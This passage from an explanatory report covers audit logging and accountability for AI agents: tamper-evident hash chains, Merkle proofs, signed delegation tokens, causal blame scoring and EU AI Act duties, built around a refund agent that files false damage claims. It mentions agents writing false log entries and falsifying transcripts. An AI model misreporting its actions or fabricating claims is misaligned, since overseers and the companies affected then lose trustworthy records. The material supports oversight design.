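The auditor's separate copy of the final hash is essential. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records what agents do on a user's own computer. PunkGo protects the log from the agents, but the paper acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could stop the program, edit the entries and rebuild the whole log. The retailer could guard against this by sending its latest hash to an outside auditor every night.

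Hashes can't detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it, or an action that nobody logged. If the agent logs transit damage that didn't happen, the hash chain preserves the false entry. An agent should therefore not write its own record, especially since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts in July 2026. The payment software could write the entry instead, and the retailer could compare the log with records it doesn't control, such as the carrier's damage reports.

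Checking a chain from the beginning also requires reading every entry, including other customers' data. PunkGo avoids this with a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the entries, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. To prove that one entry belongs to the log, the retailer supplies one hash from each level of the tree. For 10,000 entries, that takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. The carrier could verify a disputed refund without seeing the other entries.

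### Who gave the agent its authority

The refund entry names the manager who set the agent's limit, but the manager could deny having agreed to it. Nian and colleagues describe a proposal by South and colleagues (2025) that would make this harder. Agents would carry signed tokens stating what they may do, in a form that software can check. For the refund agent, signed delegation might work as follows:

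1. The operations manager signs a statement that refund agent 7 may pay refunds of up to $200 for the retailer until 31 March. The signature requires a private key that only the manager holds.
2. The agent attaches the statement to each payment request.
3. The payment system uses the manager's public key to check the signature, then checks the agent's identity, the amount and the date.
4. If everything matches, the system pays and copies the statement into the log.

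This is better than letting the agent use the manager's password, which would make its payments look like the manager's own. However, Nian and colleagues point out that the tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. The signature shows that the manager allowed refunds of up to $200, but it doesn't show that the manager accepted false reports of transit damage.

The link between an action and the person responsible for it can break when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the refund agent asks another company's agent to claim the money back from the carrier, and that agent chooses a plug-in to file the claim. The carrier's log may show only the plug-in. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents pass instructions and credentials along such chains, but that companies rarely verify the links cryptographically or say explicitly who is accountable for them.

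PunkGo limits the damage by letting an agent pass on only part of its authority. An agent with a $200 limit could give another agent a $50 limit but not a $300 one. This works while one program checks every handover. If handovers crossed several companies, each company would have to recognise the others' signatures and preserve its part of the audit trail. Nian and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

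*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) goes further by requiring each agent to sign every message and cite the earlier messages that led to it. An investigator can follow the citations back from the harm, then rerun events without a particular message to see whether the harm still occurs. If two agents each sent a command that would have caused the harm by itself, each receives a responsibility score of one half.

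In Du and Chen's tests on constructed incidents with known causes, language models acting as judges assigned blame to someone even when the harm was an accident, while Audita assigned it to nobody. This helps guard against blaming whoever appears last in the log. But the method assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, so it would miss the influence between two pricing algorithms that respond to each other's public prices.

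### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that only handles shopping refunds would probably not qualify.

The duties have not started. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI covered by EU product-safety law, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Zhang and Kurtz and Krawiecka wrote before the change and give the old date.

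Three sets of duties matter most for traceability:

- **Logging:** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page sets out. The events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- **Human oversight:** Under Article 14, which artificialintelligenceact.eu also reproduces, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. That includes being able to override its output or stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
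- **Retention:** Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Developers have the same duty under Article 19, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* page shows.

Article 12 requires logs from remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, to identify the people who checked a result. It doesn't require this for other high-risk systems, so a company could meet the article's wording without logging who approved an action. European trading rules, by contrast, require firms to record who approved each material change to an algorithm. Article 12 also doesn't mention protecting logs from alteration.

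Companies will still need evidence that people actually oversee their systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart isn't enough. It recommends documenting the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, how to escalate a problem, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

International guidance that followed a meeting of AI safety experts in Singapore in May 2026 covers more than the Act's logging rule. Its more than 100 contributors ask developers to log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, as well as its actions. Such a log might have preserved a plan by the refund agent to request a photograph. Nian and colleagues concentrate on actions that a rule might cover, which produces a smaller record and relies less on text that may be inaccurate.

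The Singapore guidance is more practical about who does the work. It assigns developers to build the logging, deployers to configure and protect it, and whoever coordinates several agents to keep their records consistent. But its auditability principle has no measures like those of Nian and colleagues for judging whether a record is good enough. It also describes tamper-evident logs as part of a common regulatory baseline, though the wording of Article 12 does not go that far.

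### When models, logs and staff are gone

None of Nian and colleagues' five properties covers how long a record must last. Suppose the carrier sues the retailer three years after the false claims. If both companies deleted their logs after six months, the surviving technical documentation might describe how the supplier meant the agent to work, but it would not show what the agent did. Other evidence would have disappeared too:

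| What has changed | What an investigator can't establish | What the companies could have kept |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has retired the model | How that version would handle an old claim | The parameters, software and settings of each version |
| The carrier has updated its database | What information the agent had | A copy of the inputs as the agent received them |
| The retailer has rewritten its policy | Which rule applied | Every dated version of the policy |
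| The operations manager has left | Why the manager approved the agent | The manager's written reasons and the test results behind them |
| The signing keys have expired | Whether a signature was valid at the time | Old public keys and the dates when they were valid |

The supplier would also need to keep the reward, the training data and the weekly training records to show how the agent learned the strategy.

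Even a saved model may give a different answer when someone reruns it. Du and Chen can reproduce a result exactly only if they use the same parameters, software settings and random choices, and run one request at a time. Running several together can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change the rounding. For example, with rounding to three significant figures after every step, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Even tiny rounding differences can change which word a model produces next.

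If another company hosts the model, an investigator may have to repeat the request many times and report how often each result occurs. Suppose the agent pays an old claim in 70 of 100 reruns. Its true payment rate is probably between 61% and 79%, so paying was typical of that version. Reruns can test an explanation of what the agent did on 3 March, but they can't establish what it did or why. The investigator needs a record made at the time to show what it did.

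Storage would cost the retailer little. If each complaint produced 50 kilobytes of text, 10,000 complaints a day would produce about 180 gigabytes of logs a year. Storing them would cost less than $4 a month at an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. If each weekly model took up 200 gigabytes, storing a year's versions would cost about $208 a month. By comparison, the false claims cost $4,000 a day.

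Keeping old models usable is likely to cost more, because someone has to maintain compatible software and hardware and know how to run them. A retailer that rents its agent would need a contract requiring the supplier to preserve each version and give investigators access.

### What to delete

The record most useful to an investigator also intrudes most on people's privacy. The refund log contains customers' names, addresses and messages, perhaps photographs taken in their homes, and the decisions of named employees. EU data protection law requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and restricted access, but acknowledge that they haven't established which privacy measures would leave a record good enough for an audit.

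The AI Act does not resolve this conflict. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules, but the Act lets data protection law override it. A company that wants to keep customers' messages for ten years will need a justification beyond the Act's logging rules.

Keeping personal data outside the hash chain is a partial solution. The retailer could put a hash of the customer's message in the log and store the message separately, so that it could later delete the message without breaking the chain. It should also mix a secret random number into each hash and delete that number with the message. Otherwise someone could recover short items, such as phone numbers, by hashing every possibility. But once the message is gone, nobody can rerun the claim or check what the customer wrote.

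The retailer could also keep full records of disputed and consequential actions, plus a random 1% of the others. For the remaining actions, it would keep only the amount, the category, the versions, the approval and whether the carrier had reported damage. Over 90 days the agent handled 900,000 complaints, of which 9,000 led to false claims. The 1% sample would preserve about 90 of the false claims in full, which should be enough to study the strategy, and the retailer could still use the shorter entries to count how many there were.

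A sample is much less useful in a dispute over one claim, because the full record of that claim has probably been deleted. The retailer should keep the details until the deadline for legal action has passed, where data protection law allows this, and suspend deletion as soon as anyone reports a problem. In the refund case, it should have suspended deletion in the sixth week, when the finance analyst noticed the rise in transit damage.
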